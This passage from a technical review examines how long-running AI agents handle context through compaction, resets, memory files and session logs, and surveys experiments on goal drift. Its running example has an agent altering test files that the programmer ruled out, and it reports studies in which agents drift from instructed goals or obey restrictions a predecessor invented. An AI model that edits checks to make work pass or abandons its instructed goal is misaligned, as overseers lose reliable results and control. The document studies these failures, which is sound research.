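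The effect on total tokens is less obvious, because the model receives its whole context at every step and these sessions stay fairly short. Their inputs average about 67,000 tokens, compared with about 99,000 for the earlier agent that compacts at 180,000. Even with the opening steps included, the agent that resets processes about 84,000 tokens for each step of actual work, slightly less than the agent that compacts. Prices would narrow or reverse this gap, since text that a server has already processed costs less. Compacting earlier would bring a similar saving, but the delay from resetting is harder to avoid.

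Repeating work can take longer than rereading. In the date bug example, an agent with no record of the rejected library might spend 30 steps installing it, adapting the code and discovering the time zone problem again. Or it might miss the problem and keep the library. Setup scripts and saved tests prevent some repetition because the agent can run them without working out how to start or check the program. They don't record the reasons behind earlier decisions, so someone has to write those down.

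### Memory files and stale notes

Unlike a handoff note, which is written for the next run, a memory file can grow over many runs and even many tasks. It is also useful without a reset. For example, an agent might write down a build command in its first hour and look it up after several compactions. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's engineering posts, describes a Claude agent that kept tallies over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon. Its notes on objectives, explored regions and combat strategies let it continue across resets.

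Sonnet 4.5 often wrote summary files without being asked, especially near the end of its context window. Cognition tried relying on these notes instead of its own compaction and summarizing systems, and performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the agent didn't realize what it was missing. In some cases, the agent used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Cognition thought better prompts would very likely improve the notes, and Anthropic has since deprecated Sonnet 4.5. But choosing what to record is hard for any model, because an agent has to choose before it knows what it will need.

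Anthropic's current advice is mostly meant to make that choice easier. Its general guide recommends a structured format such as JSON for facts like test results, and ordinary prose for progress notes. For Fable 5, the advice is to store one lesson per file with a one-line summary at the top, so that the agent can find a relevant lesson without reading them all. The agent should record both corrections and approaches that worked, "including why they mattered", but not copy what the code or chat history already contains. The summarizing prompt for Fable 5.1 likewise asks for approaches the agent tried or set aside, and why.

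Recording the reason for a decision lets a later run check whether the decision still applies. If the date agent writes only "don't use the other library", it will go on avoiding that library even after its developers add support for time zones.

Stale notes are harder to deal with than missing ones because an agent may look for a fact it lacks but has little reason to check one it already has. A progress file might still list two tests as failing after someone has fixed them, or name a function that no longer exists. Running the tests at the start of each session catches such errors, but it won't catch an outdated note about the user's preferences, because no test covers those.

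Notes can also contradict one another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that, in records of the company's own staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, a single request could contain both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. This happened because the general prompt, saved instructions and user's request came from different places. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning. Claude Code reads a project file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic now recommends keeping short and using mainly for pitfalls that the agent would not discover from the code.

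According to the same article, Claude Code now saves memories automatically, whereas Anthropic used to encourage users to add them by hand. This saves effort, but notes can accumulate without anyone having read them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, then reorganizes the memories. It is meant partly to find mistakes that recur across sessions, which a single agent can't see. Developers can let it change the memories automatically or approve each change first. Approval takes time, but a wrong memory can affect every later session that reads it, while a wrong handoff note may mislead only the next one.

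### Recoverable session logs

Another approach is to keep the full record outside the context, so that text removed from the context isn't lost. Anthropic does this in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on its servers. Each event in a session goes into a log that the harness can add to but not rewrite. The log is also stored separately from the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event.

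*Scaling Managed Agents* justifies this design on the grounds that compaction, pruning and memory files all involve choosing what to keep, and it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. If the choice turns out to be wrong, the agent can still use getEvents() to request a slice of earlier events from the log. It can continue from where it last stopped reading, go back to the events just before a certain moment, or reread the background to an action. The harness can also filter or rearrange the events before passing them to the model.

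In the date bug example, suppose a summary records that the agent rejected the other library but not why. The agent could look up the steps around that decision and find the error about time zones. This would take one request and perhaps a few thousand tokens, far less than repeating the experiment.

Models can already be good at choosing what to read. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter tool outputs before they reached its context. But the model knew what question it was trying to answer in that test, while an agent that has lost part of its history may not know there is anything to look for.

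Suppose the summary omits the library altogether. At step 300, the agent considers switching to it, and nothing in the context suggests that it has tried this before. The log still contains the whole episode, but the agent has no reason to request it, so it switches. Cognition saw the same problem with Sonnet 4.5's notes and wrote that the model "didn't know what it didn't know".

A harness could reduce this problem by keeping a short index in the context, with entries such as "tried another date library, events 212 to 240". Each entry takes only a few tokens, and the event numbers would help the agent retrieve the events, because getEvents() selects them by their position in the log. Someone or something still has to decide which events to index. A simple alternative is to require the agent to search the log before any major change, though many of those searches would find nothing.

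## Does removing history remove drift?

Whether removing an agent's history removes its drift depends on what in the history causes the drift. If the cause is the amount of text, any way of shortening the context should help. If the cause is a record of the agent's bad behavior, an accurate summary of that behavior could do as much harm as the full record.

### Three explanations of drift

One possible cause of drift is that a long context is unfamiliar to the model. The general case for shortening an agent's context rests on this idea. If this is right, any shortening should help, as long as the remaining text looks ordinary.

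Another possible cause of drift is pattern continuation, the learned tendency to repeat what the history contains. An agent that has already changed four test files becomes more likely to change a fifth. On this view, shortening the history helps only if it removes the pattern, and a summary that reads "updated four tests to match the new date format" would preserve it.

Drift could also come from dilution. To produce each word, a model gives different weights to the earlier parts of its input, a process called attention. As the context grows, that weight is spread over more text, which can leave less for the instructions. If dilution is the cause, removing irrelevant text should reduce drift, regardless of what the text contains.

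*Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, lists three similar explanations and treats them as complementary. More than one may well be at work, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Long history without bad behavior | Short history with bad behavior | Accurate summary of a drifted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Drift, if the text is unusual | Little drift | Should correct the drift |
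| Pattern continuation | Little drift | Drift | May pass the drift on |
| Dilution | Drift | Little drift | Should correct the drift |

The last column matters most for compaction, but most of the evidence concerns the other two.

### Long histories without bad behavior

In the harder version of their stock-trading experiment, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to their real goal of low emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64.

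To test whether length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. They then put the agents under the usual pressure to favor profit. These agents drifted much less than those that had gone through the profit phase, and longer messages made little difference, which suggests that the distance between the goal and the decision does not explain most of the drift. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to hold stocks it should have sold.

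This counts against dilution as an explanation, and also against unfamiliarity, since a message of one token repeated thousands of times is very unusual. It isn't conclusive, because such a message is easy to ignore and may not compete for attention the way real emails and price tables do.

Tests by Chroma and by Du and colleagues showed that longer contexts can reduce accuracy. But Du and colleagues found a loss even when the models could not attend to the extra text, so competition for attention can't explain it. The tests also used single questions, with no earlier behavior for the models to continue. A long context could therefore make an agent less accurate without making it pursue the wrong goal.

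### Histories full of mistakes

In a reverse test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too.

This fits pattern continuation, but Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score is also hard to interpret here, since an agent that copies the nonsense can't call its trading tools and so gets the maximum score even though it isn't pursuing any other goal. A history of random strings is also unfamiliar as well as bad, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects the agent.

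Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the mistakes.

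The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This separated two effects:

- **Length.** When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, remained nearly perfect.
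- **Errors.** The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was. This was true of the very large models too.

The number of turns was the same in each comparison, so only pattern continuation predicts the second effect. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning.

In one experiment, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when a sliding window kept only the most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. This doesn't show whether the length of the history or the errors in it cause the drift, since a smaller window reduces both. The remedy also depends on the latest total containing everything the model needs, which is unusual for a task. If that total is already wrong, the model makes fewer new errors but still carries the old one forward.

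Asking the models to check their earlier work helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

But those reasoning models barely needed the help. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taught them to aim for success instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the harness deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn fresh. If the second reason is right, pruning old reasoning may protect an agent from drift as well as save space.

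Most current agents reason before they act, so this effect may be disappearing. There is weaker evidence of similar failures in agents. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that mistakes building on earlier mistakes played a part in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). They had no comparison with corrected histories, and a run can repeat a mistake simply because the problem is too hard. The search experiments by Xia and colleagues have the same limitation, although they also found that runs that had already made more failed attempts were generally more likely to end badly.

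### Taking over a drifted run

*Inherited Goal Drift* tested for changes of goal, which are different from arithmetic errors. It gave newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the goal of maximizing profit in the stock-trading simulation, then pressured them to favor the environment. Apart from small fluctuations, they showed no drift over 30 steps, so they had largely overcome the problem that Arike and colleagues found in models from 2024.

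The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and made each newer model continue it for 10 steps, with the goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

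A 30-step history did almost no harm when the model had produced it while keeping to its goal, but often did harm when it came from another model that had drifted. Length alone can't explain the difference. Unfamiliarity might explain part of it, because another model's writing may differ from what the model would write itself. All the models also continued the same drifted run, so some of the results may depend on the contents of that run.

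An earlier experiment by Arike and colleagues suggests the same. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own run, but sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o mini's. However, a large gap between the two models remained, and most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

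A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet consistently kept to the old one. These models had not drifted, since they had followed their instructions until the prompt changed without notice. But the test shows that a model's history can outweigh a correct instruction at the top of the context.

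The effect also depends on the task. The researchers built a second simulation, in which an agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. The agent must put insured patients first, but it faces pressure to put the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini here, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

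Some apparent drift came from a vague system prompt, not from history. GPT-5-mini struggled to recover consistently unless the prompt stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Shortening the context wouldn't make that instruction clearer. Cognition also relieved context anxiety without removing any history.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. The two that resisted best were from OpenAI, but OpenAI reported in 2026 that its long-running model still had trouble remembering instructions on long runs.

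### Reminders and new conversations

If a bad history can outweigh a correct instruction, one possible remedy is to repeat the instruction. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well this works in ordinary conversations.

The researchers split complete instructions into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about a boy making snowballs while some of them melt. In the split version, the user first asks how long the boy needs to get ready, then mentions his hourly rate, the target of 60 snowballs and the melting in later messages. The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and querying databases.

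Performance fell by an average of 39% when an instruction was split into pieces that arrived one at a time. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both became much less reliable when the instruction came in only two pieces, so length was not the main problem.

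For these two models, the researchers also tried two kinds of reminder. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks, out of 100:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then the full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
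| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Whether the model gets the single list or the list at the end of a conversation, the last thing it receives is a complete set of requirements. The only difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers. With that history, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini about 18 points lower. Adding the list at the end recovered roughly half of what the models had lost, and starting a new conversation with the same list would have recovered the rest.

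Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the problem to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the others, perhaps because they wrote longer answers with more room for assumptions. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the reasoning models ignored their earlier mistakes, possibly because a wrong total doesn't look like part of the task the way assumptions in an early answer to a vague question do. The models are now old, and the test did not involve long-running agents.

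The researchers advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This is a kind of compaction that keeps the user's requirements but leaves out the model's attempts, whereas an ordinary compaction prompt asks for both. The experiments used lists made from the original pieces, so they don't show whether a model that is already lost would write an equally good list.

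### Compaction in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test of compaction. It measures persona drift, a change in the way a model normally presents itself. In a new chat, for example, a model might say it has no favorite programming language, but after a long coding session it might name Python and explain why. The researchers collected 57 real sessions, mostly of coding work, from users of Claude Code and Codex, and 42 of these included at least one compaction.

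The researchers copied the context at chosen points in a session, added an unrelated question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the reply. Another model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers compared each model's average score with its score after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session.

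The filler was as long as the real history and probably less familiar, but it changed the models' manner less. This is further evidence against both unfamiliarity and dilution as explanations for the drift, although the inputs were only about 30,000 characters long.

Compaction did not reliably reduce or increase persona drift. In one session of 9,643 steps, the gap averaged 0.72 points, and none of the first five compactions closed it. There was no measurement after the sixth. The summaries may have carried the drift forward, but any coding work left in the context or added after a compaction could have had the same effect, since histories from unrelated sessions changed the models' manner by a similar amount.

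A short inserted exchange worked better than compaction. It reminded the model that it was an assistant and gave an example of a suitable reply, which restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. However, comparisons with placebo exchanges suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption rather than the reminder's content. Keeping the drifted history also helped models call tools more accurately when they continued the same task, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the information in the history.

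A change in favorite programming language is harmless, and a model's manner may change more easily than its goals. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compares remedies on a broader measure of behavioral drift, using only nine trials for each. A hard reset reduced the average drift score by a third, from 0.101 to 0.067, and a sliding window reduced it by 11%. The best remedy, a hybrid method, left about half of the drift. Other figures from the same comparison were withdrawn because their data could no longer be recovered, so these results deserve little weight.

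Drift could survive even when all the old text is discarded. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that compresses only the latest stretch of work and discards all earlier compressed history. The new compressed text takes nothing directly from the old one, but the agent had the old one in its context while doing the latest work, so some of its influence carries over. The paper presents this as an advantage because useful knowledge can survive this way, but bad habits could too. For example, if one summary implies that the agent may change the tests, the agent will probably change some, and the next summary will describe those changes as ordinary work.

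### Why fidelity and correction conflict

Once an agent has drifted, no compaction can be perfectly faithful to its behavior and also correct it. One can make this exact by comparing three ways in which the agent might choose its next action:

- P, the probabilities of its possible actions given the full history.
- Q, the probabilities given the compacted history.
- R, the probabilities if it followed its original instructions.

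Let d measure the distance between two of these, defined as the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality:

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).

The left side is the drift before compaction. On the right, d(P, Q) is the loss of fidelity, and d(Q, R) is the drift that remains. Rearranging gives

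remaining drift ≥ original drift − loss of fidelity.

Suppose the agent with the date bug has a 70% chance of changing another test at its next step, but the chance should be zero under the programmer's instructions. If compaction changes the probability of any set of actions by at most 10 percentage points, the agent still has at least a 60% chance of changing a test. To remove the drift completely, compaction would have to lower the original chance by all 70 points, so it could not preserve the agent's behavior faithfully. If the agent has not drifted, preserving its behavior exactly does no harm.

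This is true whatever causes drift, but the three explanations lead to different predictions about whether an accurate summary produces faithful behavior. If drift comes from dilution, an accurate summary could bring the agent back to its instructions, because they stand out more in the shorter context. If drift comes from pattern continuation, an accurate summary is more dangerous, because its account of the bad work gives the agent a pattern to continue.

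Current evaluations of compaction mostly reward fidelity to the original history. *Slipstream* (2026) checks a proposed summary against the steps the agent takes next with its original history. The summary has to preserve the facts those steps rely on and support the same plan. If the agent has already changed four tests and its next steps are to change the last two, a summary that leads it to do so passes, while one that leads it to restore the first four would fail the plan check.

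In *CompactionRL* (2026), a judge model scores summaries from 0 to 5 for faithfulness and for usefulness in continuing the work. The criteria include preserving the task's requirements, so a summary should lose points if it omits the rule about the tests folder. But a summary that preserves both the rule and the agent's plan to break it could still score well.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) also counts a lost or altered restriction as an error, but under its instructions an unverified belief "faithfully carried over is not a distortion". That standard is reasonable for judging a summarizer, which didn't invent the belief, but a summary that meets it can still pass on the agent's mistaken belief that the tests are out of date.

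Such a belief can influence an agent's behavior once it is in a summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites a case OpenAI reported in which an agent obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had invented in a summary. Making summaries less faithful is not a remedy, because careless omissions can also cause drift. In one test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), only 46% of a project's unusual requirements survived three rounds of summarizing.

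A better summary reports the facts accurately without carrying over the plan. For the date bug, it might read, "Four files in the tests folder have changed, although the programmer ruled this out. Restore them before continuing." This gives the agent the information it needs for the next step and makes clear that the changes went against its instructions.

But someone has to notice the conflict. The summarizer is often the same model that drifted, and it has read the same history. If that history has made the changes to the tests look normal, the summary will probably describe them as normal. A separate model that compares the work with the original instructions might do better, but it would need to be good at telling drift from a legitimate change of plan, since the programmer may have agreed to the new tests at step 150.

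### What a reset removes and leaves behind

A reset to the original instructions avoids this problem by dropping the agent's account of its work, but the new run also loses correct conclusions. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gives some idea of how missing history affects agents, although it studies compaction. When agents needed an earlier result, their work passed its first check 84.5% of the time if the result was still in their context word for word, and 77.2% of the time if compaction had removed it. Further attempts reduced the gap to about two points, but the average number of extra checks doubled, from 0.17 to 0.34. A full reset removes more history, so it probably hurts performance more unless the files contain what the agent needs.

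A reset also leaves the results of the drift in place. In the longer takeover test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. The other models generally invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. The study's drift score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

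A fund with $30 million in the right stocks and $70 million in the wrong ones has a score of 0.70. If the agent correctly invests another $10 million but sells nothing, the score falls only to about 0.64. Clearing the context would not sell the wrong stocks either. In the date bug example, the four altered tests remain in the folder after a reset, and the restarted agent may mistake them for the programmer's own work. The handoff note can also mislead the restarted agent, because the agent that drifted wrote it.

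If the harness knew when the drift began, it could avoid much of this loss by restoring the files and context from step 140, before the first change to the tests. The agent would then keep everything it had learned by that point. But this again requires someone to detect the drift, whereas a reset at fixed intervals does not.

No published experiment appears to have taken a run that drifted from its goal, summarized it and given the summary to a new run. The stock-trading simulation would suit such a test. Researchers could take GPT-4o mini's drifted run and have each model continue from the full history, from an accurate summary, from the same summary padded to the original length, and from the instructions alone. If a model drifted with the full history but recovered with the short summary, compaction would have corrected the drift, and the padded version would show whether length was the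 reason. If the model recovered only with the instructions alone, the summary would have carried the drift forward. Every version would need to start with the same portfolio, because a run with no stocks to sell would score better for that reason alone.

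## How much ability to finish the task survives?

Estimates of how much compaction harms an agent's performance differ widely. In *CompAct-Bench*, an agent failed about 43% of its tasks after a single compaction, although it had solved every one of them three times with its history intact. In another study, on software problems, summarizing made no significant difference to four out of five agents. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers built the two tests.

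### One compaction under a tight budget

CompAct-Bench compares models as summarizers while keeping the agent that does the work the same. It contains 79 web research questions, 96 software problems and 25 workspace tasks that involve files and other tools. The test works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task three times. The researchers keep only the tasks that it solves every time, and choose one successful run of each as the reference.
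2. They cut the reference run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Each task gets only one of these cuts.
3. The model under test condenses the history before the cut to about 10% of its length. The system prompt and the task stay word for word.
4. The agent continues from the summary, with the files as they stood at the cut. If the reference run took T actions and the cut came after action b, the agent may take at most T − b more.

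The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarizers. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). The 95% confidence intervals for these two scores don't overlap, so the choice of summarizer matters. The type of task matters even more, since average success was about 74% on coding tasks, 43% on search tasks and 32% on workspace tasks.

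Later cuts lowered success in search but raised it in coding. To find out why, the researchers also ran the agent with neither the history nor a summary. The table gives the percentage of tasks that it finished:

| What the agent started from | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, nothing | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, original files | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
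| Coding, files as they stood at the cut | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, files as they stood at the cut and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

A coding agent's edits stay in the files after a cut. The agent had edited the code in 88% of the coding tasks by the latest cut, compared with 30% by the earliest. It could therefore finish 71.9% of the late-cut tasks with no record of its earlier work, and the summary added 14 percentage points. Often little work remained, and 41% of the successful runs after the latest cut ended within two actions.

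A search agent leaves nothing behind on the web. The candidates it has ruled out and the leads it still has to check exist only in its context, so the summary has to include them all. Summaries added 26 or 27 points at every cut, although later ones should have helped more because there was more finished work to pass on. By then the agent also had fewer actions left to rebuild whatever was missing.

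Coding agents face the same problem before they edit anything. In one task, the agent had found a helper function it needed for a repair but had not yet changed any code. Four of the twelve summaries omitted the function, and the agent failed with all four because it used up its actions looking for the function again. With the eight summaries that named it, the agent succeeded four times.

### Omission and distortion

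In more than nine in ten failures, the agent ran out of actions. In the rest, it stopped early, usually with a wrong answer. The researchers link these failures to two kinds of fault in the summaries.

When a summary omits something, the agent may have to do the same work twice. One search question asked for the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked. The history contained the correct name, Seeker 1, but only in search results full of spam that gave a false name. Nine summaries dropped the correct name and three dismissed it as spam. Each time, the agent used up its three remaining actions searching again. Among failed runs in general, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact. Training can apparently reduce this repetition, since *CompactionRL* reports less repeated exploration with trained summaries.

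A distorted summary may lead the agent to stop too soon. Another question asked about a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College, which fits except that "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the reference run, the agent kept looking. But one summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted a wrong answer after two actions, with 29 still available. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer.

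A summary can also keep a fact but change how the agent uses it. In a third case, the agent had found an article with eight authors, but the question called for seven. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch. Three treated the article as ruled out and one only listed the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left open whether the article might still be the right one. With five of those, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions. A test that only counted retained facts would have scored the twelve summaries about the same.

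To estimate how common such faults are, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to list the information the agent needed at each cut, about 28 items per task. By its grading, the summaries preserved 69% of these items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the twelve summarizers, but the researchers hid the summarizers' names from it and checked some of its grades by hand.

At least 86% of the failed runs followed a summary with one or more faults, but the paper doesn't give the same figure for the successful runs. If most of those also followed faulty summaries, the faults would explain much less of the failure.

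### How much of the loss comes from compaction?

The natural control would be to let the agent continue from each cut with its full history and the same number of actions. CompAct-Bench reports no such run and in effect treats the three earlier successes as a 100% baseline. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) does include a full-history condition in its design.

The true baseline is probably below 100%, because solving a task three times out of three involves some luck. If the agent's success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the candidate tasks, it would solve the selected ones on a fourth attempt only 80% of the time. The real figure is likely higher, since an agent tends to solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

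This selection also hides any benefit of compaction. A summary might help when the agent loses track of a task with a long history, but the benchmark excludes every task the agent failed even once.

The limit on actions probably matters more. To succeed, the agent has to finish in no more actions than it took in the reference run. If it were equally likely to need more or fewer, it would fail about half the time even with its full history available. The table shows how strict this limit is. When the agent restarted from the original files and was allowed three quarters as many actions as in the reference run, it solved only 48.5% of problems that it had previously solved every time.

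An agent can often recover easily by rereading a file, and clearing old tool results is recommended partly because the agent can fetch them again. In CompAct-Bench, however, one extra fetch can turn a success into a failure because the number of actions is limited. Successful coding runs used a median of 86% of their allowed actions, and successful workspace runs used 93%. The paper doesn't report how many failed runs would have finished with a few more actions.

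The limit was looser in search, where successful runs used a median of 55%. Some summaries made the agent faster. On one question, it had spent 145 rounds on mostly fruitless searches before the cut and needed 49 more actions in the reference run. With eleven of the twelve summaries, it found the answer in a median of 14 actions. The summaries had reduced about 700,000 characters of search results to a manageable list of candidates and clues.

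The coding histories are also much shorter than those that agents normally compact. Whole coding runs averaged 8,800 tokens and the part before the cut averaged between 2,300 and 5,500, while Anthropic's default is to compact at 150,000. At the earliest cut, the summary of everything the agent had learned was limited to about 230 tokens. In tests by Cim and colleagues, models that chose their own summary length kept far more of a similarly short text, about 48% of a 2,000-token input. The workspace runs averaged 122,800 tokens, which is closer to real use. They also had the lowest success rate, but there were only 25 of them.

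The scores may also come from fewer runs than the three per summary that the researchers report. Averaging three runs should often produce thirds of a task, yet eleven of the twelve overall scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 200. DeepSeek V4 Pro's coding score of 72.4% is impossible with three runs of 96 tasks, though it would fit two.

This suggests that the 43% figure overstates the damage from one compaction, at least for an agent that can take a few extra steps. The ranking of the summarizers is more reliable than the size of the loss, because every summarizer was tested on the same tasks with the same limits.

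### Masking and summarizing compared

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, did include runs with the full history. They gave five agents the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, and let each agent take up to 250 turns. In one condition, the harness masked all tool output older than ten turns. In another, a model summarized 21 turns at a time while the latest ten stayed word for word. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem:

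| Agent | Full history | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

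For four of the agents, neither method changed the solve rate significantly, and for three of those four, both methods cut the cost by roughly 40% to 56%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which lost four points with masking and nine with summarizing, both statistically significant losses. Given these losses, Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that the methods save money without significantly reducing performance is too strong.

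The results for the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B are little evidence about summarizing, because most of its runs ended before the harness wrote any summary. Its median run lasted 15 turns, and no summary was written before turn 31. The other results don't rule out small effects either. For Qwen3-Coder, the 95% interval for the effect of summarizing ranges from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.8.

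Masking tool output did about as well as summarizing, or better. One reason is that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking it removed most of the text. Masking may do less well where tools return short results. The number of turns to wait before masking also needs tuning. In a smaller test with a different harness, OpenHands, masking output after 10 turns lowered performance drastically, while masking it after 58 turns worked about as well as summarizing.

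Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the plain Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

If summaries do hide failure, one possible fix is to ask the summarizer to point it out. The researchers tried this on 150 problems with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. The summarizer had to judge whether the agent was stuck or going in circles, and whether its work still matched the original problem. The agent solved no more problems than with ordinary summaries, and its runs became even longer. The test was small and concerned unproductive work rather than broken rules, but it suggests that adding criticism to a summary isn't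 enough to get an agent back on course.

In the cheapest method, the harness masked old output from the start and summarized only once 53 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone, and the agent solved slightly more problems than it did with its full history. However, the researchers tried it with one model on only 50 problems.

### When a shorter context does better

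According to *Slipstream*, agent systems now routinely compact their context well before the window is full. The full history would still fit at that point, but a few results suggest that compacting it can work better than keeping it.

*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the small coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 30.4% of the problems when its window was large enough for its full history. The score fell to 28.8% when the harness forced a compaction at 16,000 tokens, but rose to 31.7% when the model had written criteria for deciding when to compact. The three setups ranked the same way on a second set of problems, with scores of 19.5%, 18.6% and 20.6% respectively.

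These differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the explanation is plausible. A fixed limit can interrupt an agent mid-investigation, when it still needs the evidence. An agent that waits until it has found the cause of a bug can safely drop most of the search that led there. In the date bug example, a good time to do this would be just after the agent has traced the failures to leap years.

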